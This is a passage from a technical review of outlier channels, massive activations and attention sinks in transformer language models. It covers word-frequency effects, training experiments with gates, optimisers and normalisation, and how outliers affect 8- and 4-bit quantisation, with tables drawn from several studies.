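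Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained a similar result with 7-billion-parameter models. In their ordinary model, 46.0% of heads had a sink. When they gave each head its own gate, computed from the current token's vector, the figure fell to 6.4%. It was 41.3% with a learned gate that did not depend on the input, and 31.2% with a single gate shared by all heads. These differences make sense if each head needs to adjust its own strength from token to token.

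In another experiment, they computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, leaving out short contexts. The share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%, but the largest activation grew from 3,818 to 38,470. This growth is hard to explain if massive activations exist only to support sinks.

The result shows that training context length affects sinks, but it doesn't establish why. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, and they observed that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens. But a model trained only on long contexts has more distant text to ignore, so if their explanation is right, one might expect it to need more sinks.

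Li proposes that sinks also stabilise the model by damping differences between tokens as attention is applied in successive blocks. Clamping the massive channels in Llama-3-8B raised a measure of how much these differences could grow, from 1.41 to 7.44. The damping partly follows from the definition of a sink, because if every token takes most of its attention output from the same place, the outputs will be similar whether or not this helps the model.

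### Word frequency in BERT and RoBERTa

Puccetti and colleagues link outliers in BERT-type models to how often words occur. They ran the WikiText-2 validation set through BERT-base and compared the size of each token's values in channels 308 and 381 with the token's frequency in text like BERT's training data. Size correlated with frequency much more strongly in both channels than in randomly chosen ones.

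The correlation with frequency explains the importance of channel 381 better than that of channel 308. For channel 381, the correlation peaks in the middle blocks, where disabling the channel also does the most harm. For channel 308, it is strong in the early blocks and fades later, but disabling the channel hurts word prediction most near the end, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. RoBERTa also has one channel of each kind.

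Frequency and attention may be two aspects of the same effect in these models. BERT's heads often attend heavily to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a passage, all of which are very frequent. Puccetti and colleagues found that tokens with large values in the outlier channels tend to receive more attention. Disabling the two channels made this attention pattern vanish, which shows a causal link, though they published this result for only one passage.

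They also tried to show that frequency causes the outliers by training three versions of a smaller model, BERT-medium, from the same initial weights. The first version's training text had a separator token after every sentence. The second's had one only every 256 tokens, making separators about ten times rarer. The third's had separators after every sentence, but random rare tokens replaced many of the frequent ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

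| Training text | Full model | Without its most important outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Frequent tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the frequency explanation, since evening out the frequencies left no outlier whose removal did much harm. But the replacement also corrupted the text and made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could itself have weakened the effect. The second row fits poorly with the idea that the separator's frequency matters. Making separators rarer left one harmful outlier instead of two, but removing that one did more than twice as much damage.

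### Word frequency in the last layer

The clearest evidence about frequency comes from the last layer of newer models. Macocco and colleagues set its outlier channels to zero in eight models and measured how often the top prediction was the correct next token. They also tested the models with only the outlier channels kept and all others set to zero.

| Model | Accuracy, unedited | Without outliers | Outliers only | Different tokens predicted, unedited | Without outliers |
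|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
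| StableLM-2-12B | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made predictions more varied, because the models predicted frequent tokens less often. With only its outlier channels, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. This strategy is crude but sometimes works, since "the" or "a" is the right answer 7.5% of the time.

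The mechanism is a simple sum. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying each channel of the final vector by that token's weight for the channel and adding up the results. One can therefore add up the outlier channels and the other channels separately. In this invented example, the right next word is "States":

| Candidate | From outlier channels | From other channels | Total |
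|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| States | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Macocco and colleagues found that the 36 outlier channels in Pythia-12B add about 5 to the score of "the", whether the model predicts "the" or "States". Adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 150 compared with a word whose score is unchanged. When a rarer word is appropriate, the outlier channels still raise the score of "the", but the other 5,084 channels give the rarer word a higher total score. The outlier channels work like a fixed bias towards frequent words, which the other channels correct according to context.

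Removing these channels shows that they cause the bias, and breaking down the scores shows how. Three models are exceptions. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancel, and removing them has almost no effect. In StableLM-2-12B, removing them greatly damages the model but makes its predictions less varied.

Models can also favour frequent words without outlier channels. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier channel in its last layer, and removing it left accuracy unchanged. But the model already overused words like "the", "that" and "and". Most of the outlier channels had appeared by about step 4,000, and removing them did more and more harm after that.

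### Why removing a super weight makes stopwords more likely

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, meaning very common words and punctuation. This looks like the opposite of the effect Macocco and colleagues found for last-layer outliers, which promote these tokens. Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight of Llama-7B and averaged the model's predictions over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The probability of "the" about doubled, that of the full stop rose about fivefold, and that of the comma rose about tenfold.

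Llama-7B's super weight creates a massive activation in block 2, while most of Macocco and colleagues' outlier channels stand out only near the end of the model. Last-layer channels affect the output scores directly, but the super weight affects those scores only through the blocks that follow it.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Deleting the super weight damages the later blocks' ability to use the context, so the model loses the information that favors a particular word. It keeps a general preference for frequent words, to which the last-layer outliers may still contribute. Yu and colleagues' own example fits this explanation. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at only 9.0%, so the deletion mainly lowered the probability of "cold" rather than making the model confident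 about "the".

The choice of prompts probably enlarges the effect. The missing word in LAMBADA is nearly always a name or another content word, so a working model gives stopwords little probability there, and almost any loss of context would raise that probability. On this reading, the super weight supports the computation that finds a better answer, rather than suppressing stopwords directly.

BERT fits the same explanation. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outlier channels and had it fill in masked words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, it predicted frequent words more often and rare words less often, as Llama-7B did. They disabled the channels in every block, which would also disrupt the use of context. Macocco and colleagues suggest that their own result may differ because they studied a different type of model and defined outliers differently.

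The evidence for this reconciliation is indirect, because neither Yu and colleagues nor Macocco and colleagues made both edits in the same model. Removing the super weight and the last-layer outliers together would test it. If the explanation is right, stopwords should gain less probability than when only the super weight is removed. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the last-layer outliers from StableLM-2-12B narrowed its predictions.

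### Task information in a single channel

Some outlier channels vary a great deal between sentences, so unlike a constant, they could help distinguish one input from another. Rudman and colleagues tested whether one such channel is enough to perform a task, using the eight fine-tuned models from their study of persistence. Each of the five tasks is a yes-or-no question: whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing.

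For each model and task, they used 500 training sentences to find the channel with the highest variance. They then tried thresholds up to 50 above and below that channel's mean and kept the one that best separated the two answers on the training data. A new sentence got one answer if its value in that channel was above the threshold and the other if it was below.

The table compares this rule with the full fine-tuned model, using averages over four random seeds. It shows losses in percentage points, whereas the paper reports them as a percentage of the original score.

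| Model | Five-task average, full model | One channel | Loss in points | QNLI, full model | QNLI, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.2 | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 5.3 | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 5.4 | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 9.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 10.4 | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 14.2 | 90.1% | 69.7% |
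| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 16.5 | 86.5% | 66.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 17.0 | 92.8% | 59.7% |

GPT-2 performs almost as well with one channel as with all of them, scoring 91.69% on SST-2 compared with 91.77% for the full model. The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is because they include RTE, where the full GPT-2 reaches only 61.6% and guessing scores about 50%, so accuracy has little room to fall. For Pythia-410M, the result depends heavily on the task. With one channel, it matches the full model on QNLI but scores 47.7% on RTE, no better than guessing.

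The highest-variance channel isn't always the most informative. In BERT, the channel with the fifth-highest variance, used alone, scores only 0.56% below the full model on QNLI, while the highest-variance channel scores over 22% below it. When Rudman and colleagues tested every channel separately, those with higher variance generally did better, and several could perform the task alone.

Fine-tuning may explain much of this. It trains the model to separate its representations of sentences with different answers, so any channel that lies partly along the direction of separation will predict the answer. Wide separation between the two groups along a channel also gives that channel high variance.

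The threshold test is correlational, so it shows that the answer can be read from a channel, but not that the model reads it there. Removal experiments test whether the model uses a channel, and they give a different ranking. Kovaleva and colleagues badly damaged fine-tuned BERT by disabling two channels, although BERT is one of the models whose highest-variance channel classifies poorly. But they disabled the channels in every block, so the damage could come from disrupted attention as well as from lost task information. Replacing a channel with its mean only in the final sentence vector, just before the classifier, would show whether the classifier depends on that channel.

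## Training experiments: what makes outliers form

A trained model can collapse without its outliers because its weights have adapted to them, even if a model trained differently would never have formed any. To find out whether language models need outliers, researchers train them from scratch with one part of the design or training method changed. Most of these experiments bear on one of two explanations for outliers, the softmax in attention or Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights.

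### Variations on a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on web text, then retrained it about forty times with different settings. They report a usual training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion. The table shows perplexity on C4, the largest activation, and the share of attention heads with a sink, meaning a token in the first half of a 64-token passage that receives over 30% of the attention on average.

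| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| normalise each layer's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| the same, but on the input side normalise only queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| replace normalisation with Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| add an input-dependent gate to each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
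| feed-forward layers without a gate (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| feed-forward layers with a single matrix | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The first four changes reduced the largest activation by 86% to 98% without making the model worse at predicting text. The paper gives one result per design and no spread across random seeds, so the improvement from 10.1 to 9.8 may not be reliable, but the differences in activation size are much too large to be due to chance.

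The extra normalisation works by limiting how much a layer can add to the residual stream. With 4,096 channels, no normalised value can exceed 64 before the learned weights apply. If those weights are near 1, at least nine layers must add to the same channel for it to reach 520. In an ordinary model, a single layer can add a value in the thousands.

The query-key variant nearly eliminated massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as confirmation that these activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that training suppresses them because this variant computes value vectors from the stream without normalisation, so a huge activation would enter them at full size.

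Dynamic Tanh replaces each value x with γ·tanh(αx) + β, where γ, α and β are learned. It treats every channel separately, so a huge value in one channel no longer shrinks the others or turns the whole vector into a near-constant one. Sinks still became more common. These models must form them in some other way, so sinks don't require massive activations.

The feed-forward results qualify the explanation from the weights. A gated layer's output grows with the square of its input, but the ungated GELU layers produced a peak almost as high, so outliers do not require this quadratic growth. They do not require feed-forward layers either. The attention-only model also formed outliers, though these were about a sixth of the usual size and built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

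### Weight decay and learning rate

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned it off, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, probably because nothing was shrinking the amplifying weights. Perplexity rose to 10.4, and the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%. The larger activations don't help because of normalisation. Once two channels dominate a token's vector, tripling both leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged.

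The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The peak rose from 1,447 at a rate of 0.000075 to 3,818 at 0.0003, then fell to 2,723 at 0.0012. Perplexity was best at 0.0006, where the peak was 3,773. Training on twice as many tokens improved perplexity to 9.5 and gave 63.3% of heads a sink, but the peak dropped to 1,848. The size of the outliers is therefore a poor guide to how well training has gone.

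### When outliers appear during training

The Pythia models are convenient for studying how outliers grow because EleutherAI published 154 saved copies of each model from different stages of training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, examined nine of these models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten text passages through each copy and divided the largest activation in every layer by the median.

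None of the models had massive activations at the start of training. In the first one to three blocks and the last one or two, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within about the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps, and then declined. In the middle blocks, it rose quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and was still rising when training ended. The final ratios were 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion parameters, and 3,200 in the largest.

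One formula fits both patterns:

f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step and the other five letters are numbers fitted separately for each layer. If λ is zero, the curve keeps rising, and if λ is larger, it peaks and decays. The fit is very good, with an average R² of 0.984 out of a maximum of 1, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theory of why growth takes this form. The decline in the outer blocks is ambiguous, because the ratio of the outlier to the median also falls if ordinary activations grow while the outlier stays the same.

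McClendon and colleagues found that training had settled which channels of Pythia-410m would be the largest by about step 4,000. The values in those channels kept growing long after that.

### The softmax account

Heads need sinks because attention shares must add up to one, and An and colleagues argue that this requirement eventually produces outliers. Among 1,000 other tokens with equal scores, a sink needs a score about 9.9 higher than theirs to receive 95% of the attention. Normalisation makes such a gap harder to produce because it limits the size of the vectors from which queries and keys are computed. According to An and colleagues, earlier feed-forward layers compensate by writing extreme values, which give the sink token a distinctive key.

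Kaul and colleagues tested the first part of this argument by changing the softmax. Their version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

A_ts = exp(z_ts) / (1 + Σ_r exp(z_tr))

where z_ts is the score that token t gives to token s. If all of 100 tokens have a score of −7, an ordinary softmax gives each of them 1% of the attention. Softmax-1 gives them about 8% between them, so the head can do almost nothing. In a small GPT-2 model, this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%.

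They also tested why the sink is normally the first token. When they let the first ten tokens attend to one another during training, the fifth became the sink instead. This supports the idea that the first token normally becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it, not because of its content.

The size of each head also affects sinks and outliers. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the length of queries and keys from 128 to 8, only 4.1% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 291. They think short vectors leave too little room to separate the sink's key from the others. But perplexity rose to 11.3, so the smaller heads also made the model worse overall.

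### Attention gates as a test

If a head uses a sink to reduce its own output, it should no longer need the sink once it can reduce that output directly. An and colleagues had already found that small GPT-2 models formed no outliers when they could scale the output of attention. Their scaled model reached a perplexity of 26.95 on WikiText-2, compared with 27.24 for the ordinary one. Its loss fell faster early in training, but both models ended with about the same loss.

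*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale. Its main model is a mixture of experts with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. Each variant of the model was trained on 400 billion tokens. A typical gate multiplies each attention output by σ(xW), a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's normalised vector x. The activation column below shows the largest value in each layer, averaged over the layers.

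| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| on each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| one per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| on each number, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| on the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| learned, but independent of the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| on each number, but limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

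The last row is a particularly good control because its gate depends on the input, like the one in the second row, but can never reduce an output by more than half. The sink and the outliers remained, as one would expect if heads need a way to reduce their output to nearly zero.

In the same row, the limited gate achieved almost half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity while leaving the outliers in place, so removing outliers does not explain all of the improvement. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to the non-linear step that a gate adds between two matrices. Extra parameters are not the main reason, because the gate with one value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and worked better than four additional experts with 400 million.

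The value-vector gate cut the largest activation by 88% but left nearly 30% of attention on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar result in their 7-billion-parameter model, where a single gate shared by all heads reduced the largest activation to 316 but left many of the attention sinks. Gates computed only from a token's position or only from its original embedding hardly helped, leaving peaks of 1,755 and 1,966 respectively. This suggests that a useful gate needs information that earlier layers have gathered from the context.

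### The Adam account

The softmax account explains why a model might need an unusual vector at the first token. It doesn't explain why extreme values line up with single channels, or why some channels are large at every token. Adam could explain the alignment because it treats each weight separately. It changes a weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients about the same step as weights with large ones.

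Suppose that the gradients of two weights stay at 1 and 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradients along them are 0.714 and 0.700, and Adam again takes equal steps along both. Together, these steps move only the first original weight. Adam's direction therefore depends on the axes, while gradient descent takes the same step with either set. Training with Adam thus breaks the symmetry that would otherwise make all channels equivalent.

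Kaul and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 model of 130 million parameters with several optimisers. All five runs in the table used softmax-1 and a form of RMSNorm with one learned weight for the whole vector. Kurtosis is about 3 when no channel stands out.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
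| gradient descent with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| gradient descent without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately, produced outliers too. Gradient descent did not, even though its runs were eight times as long and gave outliers more time to grow. The difference in training length makes the perplexities hard to compare.

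Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser called OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step along the rotated axes, and then rotates the step back. Any preference for particular axes therefore applies to random mixtures of many weights. A model trained with OrthoAdam was almost as good as one trained with Adam for the same number of steps, and its activations were close to normally distributed.

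OrthoAdam worked only in combination with the other changes. Kurtosis was 380.9 with the usual separate normalisation weight for each channel, and 188.4 with LayerNorm. Rotating the gradients can't make all channels equivalent if the model contains weights that each belong to one channel, so Adam is not the only thing that makes channels differ.

### Learned rotations and blocks without normalisation

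*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reached similar conclusions with optimisers that calculate a rotation from the gradients instead of choosing one at random. These optimisers are called non-diagonal because they do more than rescale each weight separately. SOAP, for example, applies Adam along axes that follow the main directions of recent gradients.

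He et al. also designed the Outlier Protected block, a transformer block without the usual normalisation. It multiplies each layer's output by a factor below 1, smaller in deeper models, before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalises queries and keys to keep attention from collapsing onto single tokens, which makes training unstable.

Their kurtosis differs from that of Kaul and colleagues. They first calculate each channel's root mean square over all tokens, s_j, and then compute

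κ = mean of s_j⁴ / (mean of s_j²)²

This is 1 if all channels are equally large and d if one channel is far larger than the rest. The table shows results for OPT models with 125 million parameters, trained on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. AdamW is the common version of Adam with weight decay.

| Design | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
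| ordinary block | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| Outlier Protected block | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

SOAP lowered both kurtosis and perplexity in every design. The gated model's kurtosis also depended heavily on other training settings. It was only 4.5 with a lower learning rate and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout alone raised it to 28.8.

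The new block also worked in larger models. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens, it closely matched an ordinary model's loss and kept kurtosis at least ten times lower throughout training. At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary model's kurtosis passed 600, while the new block's peaked below 10 at the same loss. These runs lasted only 6 billion tokens, which is very short for a model of that size. He and colleagues also tried raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which makes step sizes differ less between parameters. This also kept kurtosis below 10, but the large model learned noticeably more slowly.

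Outliers can form without learned normalisation weights. He et al. found the highest kurtosis of all in an ordinary design whose normalisation had no learned weights. When Kaul et al. used a single weight for the whole vector, outliers shrank by about 40% but did not disappear. Dividing by the vector's overall size must therefore contribute to outliers.

He et al. propose that outliers grow when the vectors of different tokens become too alike. They derive an identity that shows greater similarity between tokens must raise either the kurtosis or the correlations between channels. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. But a channel with the same huge value at every token would also make the tokens similar, so the matching peaks don't establish which came first.

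### Different causes for different outliers

The two accounts are compatible if the softmax mainly causes massive activations and Adam mainly causes all-token outliers. Kaul and colleagues trained four versions of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 that allow a direct comparison:

| Version | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax, Adam | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
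| softmax-1, Adam | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Changing the softmax reduced the outliers at the first token but did not affect the others. Changing the optimiser did nearly the reverse. With both changes, outliers almost disappeared and perplexity did not change. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two changes lowered first-token kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1.

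The first token evidently has both kinds of outliers. With softmax-1 alone, its kurtosis was still 175.4, close to the 144.2 of the other tokens, which suggests that only its all-token outliers remained.

A Llama-style model of the same size fits this pattern less well, because OrthoAdam alone had no effect. First-token kurtosis was 435.0 with Adam and 435.8 with OrthoAdam, and for other tokens it was 170.0 and 169.5. Two runs with different optimisers would rarely agree so closely, so one of the reported results may be a mistake. If both are correct, Adam's influence on all-token outliers depends on the architecture.

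SOAP made the outliers much smaller without any change to the softmax, lowering the ordinary block's kurtosis to 5.1. Some massive activations may still have survived, so this result may not contradict the division. The kurtosis measure averages over tokens before comparing channels. In a model with 768 channels and passages of 512 tokens, a single channel could be up to about 180 times the typical size at the first token and still give a kurtosis of 5.1.

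Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which does not force attention shares to add up to one. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 510. Massive activations disappeared, but all-token outliers, which they call "residual sinks", remained.

These results also explain why An and colleagues could attribute outliers to the softmax alone, since their threshold left out most all-token outliers.

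### Replacing an outlier's function

Qiu, Huang and colleagues suggest that all-token outliers control the scale of the other channels during normalisation, and that sinks play a similar role in attention. If a token has 2,048 channels, with one at 100 and the rest around 1, RMSNorm divides them all by about 2.4. The ordinary channels shrink to about 0.4. The outlier is still about 41, but the learned weight for its channel can be tiny. A weight of 0.006, which the researchers observed, reduces it to about 0.25.

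This gives a reason for the outlier's size but only partly for its position in a single channel. RMSNorm divides by a measure of the whole vector's length, so a large component spread over many channels would shrink the others just as much. However, the tiny normalisation weight can remove the outlier from the output only if the outlier sits in one channel. That fits with OrthoAdam's failure in models with a separate weight for each channel. Adam and the normalisation weights probably both favour single channels.

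Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In some runs they capped the values in the residual stream, and in others they gave the model another way to adjust its vectors. "Gated" in the table refers to a gate on the attention output.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| ordinary, values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
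| ordinary, values capped at 100 or 10 | – | training failed |
| gated | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| gated, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| gated, learned scaling before normalisation | 640 | 1.954 |
| gated, second gate after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

The cap was disastrous for a model without gates in its attention layers. With those gates, the model could train with every value held to 10 or less, and its loss rose by only 0.003. A second gate, placed after normalisation, reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss. The learned scaling in the row above lets a moderate value in the stream become large only inside the normalisation step. These runs suggest that a model needs some way to adjust the strength of its signals, and that it forms outliers when its design provides no other way.

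The differences in loss are small. A change of 0.003 corresponds to about 0.3% in perplexity, and the smallest differences could be chance. The failed runs and the changes in activation size are stronger evidence.

The gated model's peak of 2,800 is also much higher than the 202 that Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained with a similar gate. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute what remains mainly to all-token outliers. Their learning rate of 0.0043 was 14 times that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which may have let these outliers grow much larger.

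The learning rate may also explain a disagreement over Dynamic Tanh. Dynamic Tanh did not harm performance in the 7-billion-parameter model, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained all their normalisation variants at 0.0003, a rate at which it is apparently stable. Qiu, Huang and colleagues could train with it only at their lowest rate, 0.0005, and its final loss was 2.216. The ordinary 2-billion-parameter model trained well at 0.0043, so some of the gap in loss may come from the lower learning rate that Dynamic Tanh required. Adding gates to both the attention layers and Dynamic Tanh brought the loss down to 1.969, almost level with the ordinary model.

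### Larger models from 2025 and 2026

Qiu, Huang and colleagues report consistent results in experiments on models with up to 24 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. They also compared several released models, which differ in many ways. Comparing them therefore provides weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it shows what happens at full scale.

Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has ordinary softmax attention, has values above 1,000 at the first token in channels 1806 and 1423. Channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens. Qwen3-Next, which has attention gates, has no massive activations, and its largest value is 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead gives each attention head a learned sink that is not a real token, and it has no massive activations either. Both Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS still have all-token outliers, such as channel 1572 in Qwen3-Next. As in the small GPT-2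 models, changes to attention remove massive activations but not all-token outliers.

The optimiser account has not had a comparable test among these models. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, would be a useful test because its developers trained it with a version of Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts its steps along the main directions of the whole gradient matrix, while Adam adjusts each weight separately. Rotating the matrix rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon should not favour single channels as Adam does. All-token outliers should then be smaller in Kimi K2 than in similar models trained with Adam. They might not vanish, because developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly to the channels.

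## Quantisation: what rounding reveals about outliers

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. It also tests which values matter, because rounding preserves the outliers and damages the values around them, the reverse of a removal experiment.

### How one channel coarsens the rest

The simplest method divides each value by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the step is

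Δ = max |x| / 127

If one channel reaches 60 and the rest stay below 0.5, the step is 60 / 127, or about 0.47. Ordinary values smaller than 0.24 round to 0, and the others round to one step. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the step is about 8.6 and every ordinary value rounds to 0.

| Original value | 8 bits | 8 bits, outlier handled separately | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
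| 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.449 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.299 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.201 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.098 | 0 |

Rounding leaves the outlier unchanged because the outlier sets the scale, so only the ordinary channels lose precision. A model could therefore fail under 8-bit rounding even if it does not use its outliers. Such a failure shows that the model depends on small differences between ordinary values.

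The damage from rounding depends on which values share a step. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) rounded the activations of Meta's OPT-66B to 8 bits in three ways. The model's average accuracy on four tests was 69.5% before rounding. It fell to 33.1% with one step for a whole matrix of activations and to 32.9% with a separate step for each token, both close to guessing. With a separate step for each channel, it was 69.4%, so 8 bits were enough when channels did not share a step.

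Giving each token its own quantisation step can't help against an all-token outlier, because the outlier enlarges every token's step. It should help more against a massive activation, because it confines the larger rounding errors to the few tokens that contain one.

Giving each channel its own rounding step would solve the problem, but it doesn't suit the hardware. A matrix multiplication sums products over all channels, and fast 8-bit circuits can apply a step only to the finished sum, so every channel in the sum needs the same step.

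### Four remedies

Researchers have found several ways around this restriction. Dettmers and colleagues keep the outlier channels in 16 bits, and Xiao and colleagues move part of the outliers' scale into the weights. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the channels so that none stands out. Yu and colleagues protect only the super weight and the massive activation it creates.

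The table gives one result for each. The percentages are average accuracy on seven tests, and the other figures are perplexities.

| Remedy | Model | Bits | Before rounding | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outlier channels in 16 bits | Fairseq 13B | 8 | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |
| scale moved into the weights | OPT-175B | 8 | 66.9% | 35.5% | 66.8% |
| rotation | Llama-2-7B | 4 | 5.47 | 83.12 (SmoothQuant) | 6.10 |
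| one massive activation restored | Llama-7B | 8 | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |

### Separating or rescaling the outlier channels

Dettmers and colleagues split each matrix multiplication in two. Channels with any value above 6 go through a 16-bit multiplication, the rest go through an 8-bit one, and the model adds the results. More than 99.9% of the values stay in 8 bits, so 8 bits are enough for the ordinary channels once the outliers no longer set their rounding step.

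In the example above, plain 8-bit rounding stores any value over 20 to within about 1%, so the result doesn't show that the outliers themselves need 16 bits.

Dettmers and colleagues also tried a grid that runs from the smallest value to the largest instead of one symmetric around zero. This change alone lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 19.08 to 13.94. Most outlier channels are one-sided, so a symmetric grid wastes nearly half its levels on values that never occur. Once the outlier channels were multiplied separately, the asymmetric grid gave no further benefit.

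Plain rounding did the most damage to the smallest model in the same experiment, which has 125 million parameters. Its perplexity rose from 25.65 to 87.76, so the damage does not simply grow with model size.

Splitting the multiplication costs time. Xiao and colleagues measured 237 milliseconds for OPT-13B on a batch of short passages, compared with 153 for the ordinary 16-bit model. Their own method keeps everything in 8 bits. It divides channel j by a factor s_j and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves every product unchanged:

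s_j = max |x_j|^α / max |W_j|^(1−α)

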